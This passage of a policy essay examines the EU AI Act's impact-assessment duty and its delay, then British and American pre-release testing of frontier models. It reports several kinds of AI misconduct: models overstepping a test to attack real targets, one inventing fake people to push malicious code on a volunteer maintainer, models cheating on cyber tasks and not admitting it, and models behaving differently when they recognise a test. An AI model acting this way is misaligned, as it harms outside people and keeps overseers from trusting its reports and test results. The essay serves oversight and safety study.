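| The specific risks of harm to them | Late payment of money owed, rent arrears, more false alarms for some groups than others | The office and the provider together |
| Human oversight, according to the instructions for use | Trained investigators who can dismiss a flag | The provider writes the instructions, and the office finds the staff and the time |
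| What the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including internal governance and complaints | Emergency payments, a complaints desk, a manager who can switch the software off | The office, except for repairs to the software |

The office can write about half of this on its own. The risks are the hardest part. Suppose the provider reports a false positive rate of 5 per cent, and the office knows from earlier checks that about 38,000 of its claims a year are correct. The office can then expect 1,900 households a year to wait six weeks for money they are owed. Neither could have worked this out alone, because the estimate requires both the provider's error rate and the office's number of correct claims.

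But the provider may have measured its rate in a city with few seasonal workers. If 4,000 of the correct claims come from people whose income changes from month to month, and the software flags 15 per cent of them, 600 of these households will wait. With the 1,700 from everyone else, the total is 2,300. Article 13 of the Act requires the provider to state the system's accuracy and, "when appropriate", how well it works for particular groups, but the provider may not have thought of seasonal workers. If European providers answer as vaguely as many of those who filled in the American FactSheets, the office will have to find out for itself how well the software works for these workers.

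Article 27 does not require the office to test the software, but the office could still use it to score last year's claims and compare the results with what investigators found, without delaying any payments. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, makes such a test easier. It allows deployers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, in exceptional cases where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The original Act gave this permission only to providers. Among other conditions, the office must delete the data once it has corrected the bias.

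The six parts leave out some questions that other governments ask. The office doesn't have to compare the software with alternatives, show that it works better than the present method, or say whether the expected benefit justifies the harm. American agencies must at least compare benefits with the existing process, and the Dutch FRAIA, which could be used to comply with Article 27, ends with a weighing of interests. The data protection assessment fills part of the gap because EU law requires it to cover whether processing personal data is necessary and proportionate.

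The office also does not have to consult any claimants. Recital 96 suggests that, where appropriate, deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations, but recitals help courts interpret a law and do not create duties of their own.

### Reusing, updating and reporting an assessment

The duty applies to the first use of a system. In similar cases, a deployer can rely on an earlier FRIA or on an impact assessment the provider has already carried out. A second benefits office with the same software and nearly the same claimants could therefore avoid repeating much of the work. But a provider could also give every customer the same document, which is unlikely to cover local groups such as one region's seasonal workers. How often deployers can reuse assessments will depend largely on how strictly the authorities interpret "similar".

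The deployer doesn't have to review the assessment by a fixed date, but must update the information if it considers that any of the six parts has changed or become out of date. A new version of the software that flags twice as many claims would surely require an update, but the office would first have to notice the change.

After finishing the FRIA, the deployer must notify the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, and send it the completed questionnaire. The authority can waive this notice only when, under Article 46(1), it has allowed a system into use before the normal check for compliance with the Act, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. The deployer must still do the assessment.

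Most deployers will already have done a data protection impact assessment on the same system. Under the original text of Article 27, the FRIA had to "complement" that assessment. The amended text lets a deployer refer to the relevant sections of the data protection assessment, or copy them into the FRIA, if they already meet any of the obligations. In the example, the office could copy its account of who can see claimants' bank details, but it would probably have to write a new account of what happens to a family whose rent money comes six weeks late.

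### The AI Omnibus

The amendment is part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package the Commission presented as a simplification of the rules. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on the text on 7 May 2026. Parliament adopted it on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the Council, which represents national governments, adopted it on 29 June. The law was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

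It moves the duties for Annex III systems, including Article 27, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. The duties for high-risk AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. The wording of Article 27 changes only in the two paragraphs on data protection assessments and the questionnaire. The list of deployers, the six parts of the assessment and the notice to the authority stay the same.

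Many systems will have longer to comply. If a high-risk system is in use or on the market before 2 December 2027, the Act applies to it only after a significant change in its design. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If the benefits office starts using its software in November 2027, it can process about 110,000 claims before that deadline. Its FRIA would then cover a system that had been running for almost three years, which defeats the purpose of assessing before use.

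Banks and insurers have no final deadline. According to the new law's preamble, once a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a system, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design is unchanged. On that reading, a bank could buy an old credit-scoring product in 2029 and never have to do a FRIA for it.

### Reasons for the delay

According to the preamble, the technical standards that help providers comply, the guidance and the national authorities were all late, so starting on time would have made compliance much more expensive than necessary. In its proposal, the European Commission said it had learned of these problems from a public consultation, a call for evidence, "reality check" meetings with stakeholders and a panel of small and medium-sized businesses.

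In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, rejects this reasoning jointly with eight other organisations, including AlgorithmWatch and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). They argue that the Commission should have dealt with the lack of readiness by issuing guidance on time and giving the authorities enough resources, instead of reopening the law. They complain that the Commission relied heavily on discussions with industry and never produced a robust impact assessment of the Omnibus. They also point out that the delay rewards providers who rush systems onto the market before the new deadline.

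The groups welcome the FRIA's survival after what they say was industry pressure on legislators to remove or replace it. They worry that deployers will point to the data protection assessment and skip the rest. A good data protection assessment should consider all fundamental rights, but EDRi says the great majority of organisations concentrate on data security. Automating a decision can also cause harm in itself, as can using data that aren't personal. In the benefits example, the office could keep every bank statement secure and still leave 2,300 households waiting for their rent money.

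The missing standards are a better reason for delaying the providers' duties than for delaying the FRIA, because a benefits office can describe its procedures and claimants without a technical standard. But if only the FRIA had started on time, the office would have had to ask providers for error rates they were not yet obliged to supply, and in some countries there might have been no authority for it to notify. These problems make a delay defensible, but they do not explain why the office should have until 2030 if it buys the software a month before the new date.

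### The missing questionnaire

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps to enforce the Act, must produce the template questionnaire that deployers fill in and send to the authority. Under the Omnibus, the template must also have room for references to the data protection assessment. The European Commission listed "guidelines with a template" for the FRIA among the documents it was preparing, and a notice that the European Office of Cyprus reposted as *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* gave 2026 as the year. In June 2026, EDRi still described the template as forthcoming. Under the preamble to the Omnibus, the Commission is to have its supporting measures ready in good time for the new date.

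The template will largely decide how much detail an answer needs. Article 27 requires "specific risks of harm", but the questionnaire could let deployers answer "possible delays" or require them to give the expected number of people affected and the source of that figure. The article also says that the template should help deployers comply "in a simplified manner". *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, warns that a simplified process would feed a "tick box culture" and calls for discussion with affected groups and experts on fundamental rights.

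National human rights institutions asked early on for a say in the template. Their European network, ENNHRI (2025), recommended a public consultation, which it argued could save money because these institutions already know the law and the people affected. Others have drafted their own methods. Mantelero (2024), a legal scholar at the Polytechnic University of Turin, compared possible models for the FRIA and set out criteria for designing one. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, published by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, sets out a five-phase method, mainly for public authorities. AlgorithmWatch contributed to its questionnaire. The guide, which two of the Omnibus's critics worked on, helped fill the gap left by the delay to the Commission's template.

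The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed providers, deployers and experts, and concluded that many of those who develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas don't know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically, or how to reduce them.

### Selbst's argument about incentives

Even a good questionnaire depends on the people who answer it. This problem is central to the 2021 article in which the law scholar Andrew Selbst identified the two aims of impact assessments. The organisation that builds a system knows far more about it than any regulator, so the regulator has to leave many of the judgements to the organisation, which will make them in its own interest. Its lawyers want to avoid creating evidence for a lawsuit and its managers want to finish the project, so they can end up treating a searching question as routine.

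Selbst therefore expected the first aim, getting builders to think about harm early and reduce it, to be hard to achieve in the short term. He was more hopeful about the second, leaving a record that policymakers can learn from. A regulator with several hundred mediocre assessments can still find out which risks organisations look for, which they ignore and when in a project they make the important choices. He thought the practice might also, in time, help change the attitudes of the people who build these systems.

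Article 27 is poorly suited to the first aim because it applies to the deployer. By the time the benefits office fills in its questionnaire, the provider has finished building the software and the office may have signed the contract. Providers have a separate duty under the Act to manage risks during development. The FRIA could influence providers indirectly if enough public buyers refused to buy software without error rates for their own claimants, but Article 27 does not require buyers to refuse.

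Selbst wrote mainly about companies, but a benefits office, though it makes no profit, has a savings target and a reputation to protect. One manager might write that about 2,300 households will wrongly wait six weeks, and that seasonal workers are three times as likely as others to be among them. Another might write that there is a small risk of delay, which staff will monitor. The first assessment is better, but it gives journalists and claimants' lawyers a figure to quote. The second manager has little to fear unless the authority sends the form back.

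The Act's penalties do little to change this. Article 99, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, sets fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaking certain provisions, including the general duties of deployers in Article 26 but not the FRIA in Article 27. Member states must still lay down penalties for any infringement of the Act, so a deployer that skips its FRIA may still be penalised. But member states also decide whether and how far public bodies can be fined, so the consequences for the same empty form could differ considerably between countries.

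### Who sees the result

The second aim depends on who can read the assessments. The authority receives the completed questionnaire from every deployer, but the public sees much less under the registration rules in the European Commission's *Article 49* and *Annex VIII*.

| Deployer | What the authority receives | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| A benefits office | The completed questionnaire | A summary of the findings in the EU database |
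| A border agency that assesses asylum applications | The completed questionnaire | Nothing, because the entry is in a closed section and contains no summary |
| A bank that scores borrowers | The completed questionnaire | Nothing, because private deployers don't register unless they act for a public body |

The deployer writes its own public summary. This could be more informative than the "FRAIA: Yes" in the register entry for Avola, the Dutch welfare program, but a claimant could not check it against the full document. There is no public summary for policing, migration and border control, where a mistake can deprive someone of their liberty or their right to stay.

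Article 27 doesn't require anyone to approve the assessment. The authority doesn't have to read it, respond to it or publish anything based on it, and the deployer can start using the system without waiting for a reply. Canada, by contrast, requires outside approval at the highest impact level. An EU authority can investigate a system that breaks the rules and order it off the market, but it has to decide to do so, either on its own initiative or after a complaint.

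There is not yet a body of completed FRIAs to show how deployers will behave. The duty won't apply until December 2027, and any assessments done before then are voluntary and, without the official template, may differ considerably. The closest evidence comes from the Dutch pilots, whose participants were volunteers, and from data protection assessments, which EDRi considers too narrow. Both suggest that many early FRIAs will be thin, though neither used a compulsory common form that went to a regulator.

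### The case for having a record

Defenders of documentation can reply that even a dishonest or superficial assessment can be useful later, because it records what the deployer claimed to know. The judges in the South Wales case and Canada's Privacy Commissioner in the ArriveCAN inquiry used such documents, but only after someone had complained. Under Article 27, the authority will have the document from the start, along with the names of all public bodies and banks that have reported using a high-risk system.

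National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can also obtain the assessment, because Article 77 gives them access to documents under the Act when they need them for their work. The Omnibus routes their requests through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay and, if necessary, get the documents from the deployer. EDRi objects that this extra step will slow investigations and weaken independent oversight. The bodies keep any powers they have under other laws to ask the deployer directly.

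The reply is partly convincing, because an investigator is better off with a poor document than with none. Authorities can also request information, and anyone who gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response faces a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover, subject again to national rules on fining public bodies. An authority that doubts a questionnaire can therefore ask about it, and a false answer would risk a fine.

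The record's usefulness will depend on what the template requires deployers to write down. Suppose that in 2029 an equality commission receives complaints from seasonal workers about late housing benefit. If the office's FRIA contains the provider's error rate and the results of a test on last year's claims, the commission can see whether the office knew that these workers were more likely to be flagged. If it contains only a statement that staff will monitor delays, the commission will have to start with the claim files.

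## Testing the most capable models before release: Britain and the United States

The British and American governments do part of the testing of frontier models themselves, whereas a benefits office that fills in the European questionnaire depends on its provider for error rates. A developer gives access to a new model, often before its public release, to government staff, who test whether it could help someone break into a hospital's computers or make a biological weapon. They test the model's general abilities rather than one particular use.

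In Britain, the AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, does the testing. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave two reasons for creating it: developers' own safety research follows no common standard, and only governments can test for national security risks, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). TokenFeed's *The government gets early access to AI* lists agreements with five developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

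In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested a model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI before release. techUK (2024), a trade association, described the British institute's tests as early warning signs and pointed out that the institute is not a regulator. The institute has never presented its tests as safety certificates, and the developer decides whether to release the model.

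### How a test works

A test before release usually goes through these steps:

1. The developer lets the testers use the model through an interface, while the model itself stays on the developer's servers. It may switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, because the testers want to know the most the model can do.
2. The testers set tasks. For cyber abilities they use cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the model works on its own over many steps, for example to find a protected piece of data. For biology, they can ask questions about laboratory work, or compare novices who have the model's help with novices who don't.
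3. They repeat the tasks, since a model that fails once may succeed on the next attempt.
4. They compare the results with those of earlier models and human experts.
5. They tell the developer what they found, so that it can repair weaknesses before release.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in this way.

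How much the testers can learn depends on what the developer lets them see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three kinds of access:

| Access | What testers can do | What this adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send queries and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | They can find dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards |
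| Grey-box | Also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives each possible next word | They can measure more precisely, for example by seeing how close a wrong answer came to being right |
| White-box | See all the internal workings and retrain the model | They can look for abilities that the model's training to refuse requests has hidden |

Outside testers often get only black-box access and little time. Charnock and colleagues describe testing periods ranging from less than a week to more than 20 working days, and report that the British institute had under a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A week may be enough to run existing tests, but it leaves little time to design new ones for an unfamiliar ability, or to find out whether a model failed because it lacked the skill or because the test software crashed.

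### From a score to a judgement about harm

The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) used both kinds of comparison. By late 2025, models completed about half of the cyber tasks the institute rated apprentice level, up from about a tenth in early 2024. One model had completed tasks that normally require an expert with more than ten years' experience. In a biology study, non-experts who could use a model were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a difficult virology procedure as those who had only the internet.

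These figures show abilities growing quickly, but they are not estimates of harm. Someone with a feasible plan still needs materials, practical skill and the intention to hurt people. To calculate expected harm from a score, a government has to make assumptions that cannot come from testing the model.

The same test result can precede a rise or a fall in successful attacks, depending on who uses the model and how. Suppose 1,000 attackers a year try to break into hospital networks and 10 succeed, and tests suggest that a new model would triple the success rate of anyone who uses it. If 200 of the attackers use it, the number of successful attacks rises to 14. If the model also attracts 100 new attackers who use it, the number rises to 17. But if hospitals also use the model to find and repair their own weaknesses, and this halves every attacker's chances, the number falls to 8 or 9, fewer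 than before the release.

Governments tend to set a threshold of ability above which they treat a model as dangerous enough to need special measures, without predicting how many attacks will follow. This is workable, but the choice of threshold depends on assumptions about attackers and defenders, which outsiders can't judge unless somebody publishes them.

### Two published comparisons

CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 sets of tests. In one set, when CAISI used a common technique for getting around a model's refusals, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. This is a large difference in safeguards, but the test didn't measure how many people would misuse the answers or could have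 found them elsewhere. The DeepSeek models were already public, so CAISI could use the results to warn users but not to affect the release.

The AI Security Institute has measured how far open models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind closed ones in cyber abilities. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

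Policymakers can act on this result more easily than on most test scores because it gives them a deadline to plan for. If testers find a dangerous cyber ability in a new closed model, hospitals and banks may have about half a year to prepare before attackers can run an open model with a similar ability and remove its safeguards. The estimate could be wrong for the next generation of models.

### What testers can miss

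Charnock and colleagues are most concerned about false negatives, where testers fail to find a dangerous ability. More time and deeper access would reduce these, and would also reduce false alarms, because testers could repeat a surprising result before reporting it. But developers have reasons to limit access. A tester with grey-box access can work out some of a model's design from the probabilities it returns, and one who knows the weak points of its filters could leak them. Supervising testers also takes up staff time. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these problems with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and a staff member to coordinate the visit.

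A report from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, gives more weight to security. According to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, the report found no common rules for granting outside testers access, withdrawing it or managing their passwords. The two reports are compatible, because testers need better access, but widening it without such rules would give spies more ways in.

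A developer may change a model's safeguards after a test, adding a filter just before release or relaxing one later because it blocks too many harmless questions. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed ten minutes to find a general way around the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the second. A government that relied on the first result would have greatly underestimated the second model's safeguards, and in another case it could as easily overestimate them.

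Testers can also misread a success. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models in an institute test cheated on cyber tasks, and most did not acknowledge it when asked. A model that gets the right answer by a forbidden shortcut may be worse at the task than its score suggests, though its readiness to take the shortcut is also a risk. Testers therefore have to read the record of what the model did as well as count the correct answers.

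Testing just before release can also be too late. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* points out that such tests do nothing about a model that misbehaves during training or while the developer's own staff use it. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published in October 2026, similarly says that risks are emerging earlier, during development. The institute proposed to work with developers on better practices and said it was not seeking to impose requirements.

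### The July 2026 incident

A test can itself cause harm. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute ran an exercise to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, as was then standard in its cyber tests.

In ten of the runs, a model went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press a volunteer maintainer to accept the code, but the volunteer refused.

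The models' actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system during general security monitoring, and they stopped the runs within about an hour. Nobody had been watching the models' actions as they happened. The institute found no resulting harm in the outside world, but acknowledged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on human vigilance.

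The institute had deliberately connected the models to the internet, so they had not broken out of a sealed environment. No one had told them to deceive people. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made it seem impossible to solve within the rules. But the model also broke the rules in runs where it had everything it needed, so the mistake doesn't fully explain what happened.

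| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence that the other models are safer. By the calculation used for Amsterdam's pilot, 44 clean runs rule out only rates above about 7 per cent, and each of the five models averaged about nine runs. The runs also weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so one bad run could lead to others. The table also doesn't show how often Mythos 5 would do this in ordinary use, where the filters are on and the tasks are different.

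The AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, so for about two months Britain had less evidence on the abilities that worried it most. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the institute could resume most of its work, after restricting internet access, introducing live monitoring and reviewing how it designs tests.

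Other testers have had similar problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests that an outside partner had built. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records. The fourth happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August because the first search had overlooked a set of records.

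### Models that recognise a test

After the July incident, both the institute and Anthropic tried to establish whether Mythos 5 had known its targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

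*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their output more often stated that they were being tested. The institute and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

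Any test of this kind can mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a new model attacks in two of 100 simulated runs, and in 60 of the 100 it writes that the situation looks like a test. If both attacks occurred in the other 40 runs, the attack rate in those runs is 5 per cent, compared with 2 per cent overall. Testers can make this comparison only if they can read the model's reasoning, which not every developer allows. Even then, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

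Awareness can also mislead in the other direction, when a model does something harmful because it thinks the situation is a game. A developer could then argue that the model would behave better in reality. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it believes the people are simulated. The July incident supports this advice, because the model often gave that belief as its reason and the people were real.

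### The American framework of 2026

CAISI's early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include all frontier developers. In 2026 the White House set up a second procedure centered on the security agencies, separate from the rules for federal agencies' own use of AI.

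President Trump had planned to sign an executive order on 21 May. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House postponed the ceremony over concerns about competitiveness, and that the final version cut the time for government review from 90 days to 30. Trump signed it on 2 June. Under the order, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) reproduces in full:

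- The agencies develop a classified set of tests for advanced cyber abilities.
- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.
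- Government and developers together select these partners, who get the model early to strengthen their defences.

Thirty days is about 21 working days, so a developer that allowed the full period would give testers far longer than the British institute had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But 30 days is the maximum, and the order sets no minimum. The order also covers only cyber abilities, so a model whose only dangerous abilities were in biology would not qualify.

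The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, but *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls it voluntary only "in form" because of the institutions it creates. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that on 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The department used export controls, which normally restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic was able to restore the models on 1 July. The analysis also says that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Congressional Research Service mentions the action against Anthropic too, but refers to a single model with advanced cyber abilities.

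A developer deciding whether to refuse a voluntary test now knows that the government can remove its product from the market by other means. This makes refusal less likely and the word "voluntary" less informative.

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework for these tests. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites an official who said the White House had met its deadline. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the government had not disclosed the document, the measures it would use or the starting date. On 10 September, CBS News (2026) found that the framework was still not public.

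The group Protect Democracy had requested the records under freedom of information law and sued to get them. In mid-September the government released 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes them as almost entirely blacked out, except for details such as the names of two officials who took part in the discussions. In November *The Information* reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

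Meanwhile, the White House sought further promises from industry. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) reports that technology executives signed another voluntary framework in late September, for regulating themselves. CAISI seems to have been renamed too, since in October the British institute called its American partner the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

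### The case for secrecy and its limits

Some secrecy is necessary. If developers knew the test questions, they could train a model to give reassuring answers, so the British institute keeps the details of its methods confidential. A full account of how a model broke into a simulated network could teach others to do the same. Developers also share their designs more readily with someone who won't publish them, and neither government has a law requiring them to cooperate with its testers. The Congressional Research Service adds that federal systems holding sensitive information about models would attract attackers.

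These reasons for secrecy apply to the test questions, the technical findings and trade secrets, but they don't explain why the public can't know which agency decides, how long it has, what a developer can do if it disagrees, or how many models have gone through the procedure. The American government has also kept nearly all of this secret, apart from what the June order contains.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It recommends that federally funded research centres, which already have secure buildings and don't depend on developers' money, act as independent assessors, and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. Adding another assessor would take time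 and money, but the proposal answers the security argument well because the people checking the tests would have clearance to see them.

Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the case, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that criteria known only to powerful politicians and companies invite corruption as well as avoidable mistakes. There is no public evidence of corruption here. But if the government treated one developer more harshly than its rivals, outsiders would have no published rule to compare the decision with.

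Britain has been more open about its failures. The institute published the number of runs, the models' names and its errors in the July incident, and said it intended to have METR, an outside evaluator, review what had happened. Most public bodies disclose less about a harm assessment that went wrong. But the institute publishes only selected results of its ordinary tests, so the public can't work out how often it found a serious problem that the developer didn't fix.

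A short public notice for every tested model could give the version, the number of days the testers had, the kind of access they had, the areas they covered, whether the developer had switched off the model's safeguards, and whether any serious concern remained at release. A hospital or a parliamentary committee would then know how thorough the test had been, and an attacker would learn almost nothing.

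### Britain's place in the queue

Britain's access to new models depends on American companies and, increasingly, on the American government. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that both companies might not submit their newest models to the British institute because the American government had asked that its own agencies test them first. It was the second such case for Anthropic within a month.

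Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on developers' goodwill. If American agencies use the full 30 days and the developer releases the model shortly afterwards, British testers may have no time to examine it before attackers use it against British hospitals. A shared American result could fill part of the gap, but another country's experts would find it hard to check a classified test score with no explanation.

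The American government can argue for testing models before Britain does, because a model that can find unknown weaknesses in software is valuable to an intelligence agency, and every additional tester is another possible source of leaks. But it would then lack a second opinion from the British institute, which has built its own cyber ranges and tested frontier models for three years. Two teams with different methods are less likely to both miss a danger.

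### Who is consulted

Under the June order, the NSA's director consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and other defence officials. Developers help to design the framework. The order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that should receive better tools, but not as advisers on which risks to test for.

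Britain's procedure likewise involves government experts and developers. The National Cyber Security Centre helped the institute improve its security after July. Neither country appears to have an equivalent of Amsterdam's Participation Council, and it isn't obvious who would sit on one, because a frontier model can affect almost anyone.

Testers could still consult people who know the likely targets. A hospital's IT manager knows how long the wards can work without computers, and volunteers who maintain public software know how much of their day they already spend rejecting bad code. In the July incident, such a volunteer became part of a government test without being asked. The institute told GitHub, which hosts the project, only after the incident, and worked with it to notify the users the model had approached.

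### Whether government should be able to block a release

Members of Congress want to put the testing of frontier models into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the newsletter Transformer, described three major proposals, none of which had passed by early that month. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests and let the government stop a dangerous model.

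| Proposal | Who is behind it | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican supporter | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for certain unintended actions of their models, and allows limits on how fast abilities grow |

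Earlier proposals were more limited. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2025 civil rights bill that would require certain AI models to be evaluated before deployment, and a 2026 draft on transparency and security testing.

The administration objects that a power to block releases would slow American companies down. When Trump called off the May signing, he said he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports that officials contrasted his predecessor's approach, which they called top-down, with Trump's cooperation with industry. Delay can also harm safety, because the same model that helps attackers can help a utility company find its weak points first.

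Another objection is that a regulator that had to approve every advanced model today would often have to decide on the basis of a few days' testing. A false alarm could keep a useful model off the market for months, and a model whose dangers were missed would have official approval. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) describe a dilemma in which early rules may entrench policies that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. They see California's law on frontier AI as a way to gather better evidence, since it requires developers to disclose how they manage risks and gives public bodies a role in checking their claims.

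Blocking a closed model would also achieve less if an open model from abroad could soon match its cyber abilities. With open models four to seven months behind, a ban would mainly delay the spread of those abilities. The delay could still be very valuable if hospitals and software companies used it to repair their systems, but an indefinite ban would be hard to justify on cybersecurity grounds alone once the abilities were freely available.

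Supporters of a law can point to June 2026, when the government used a power designed for exports, and unpublished criteria, to force a developer to withdraw its models. The government can therefore already block a model, whether or not Congress passes a law. A statute could name the official responsible, set a time limit, require written reasons and allow an appeal, all of which would protect developers as well as the public.

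A power to block releases would also have to guarantee testers better evidence. Charnock and colleagues think white-box access, which lets testers examine a model's internals, and comprehensive information may be suitable when a decision about deployment depends on the test. With a power to block, deployment would normally depend on the test, but testers now often have only days and can see only the model's answers. The SAFE AI Act would come closest to fixing this by putting evaluators inside companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If the recent pace continued, open models would by then have overtaken the closed models that prompted the bill.
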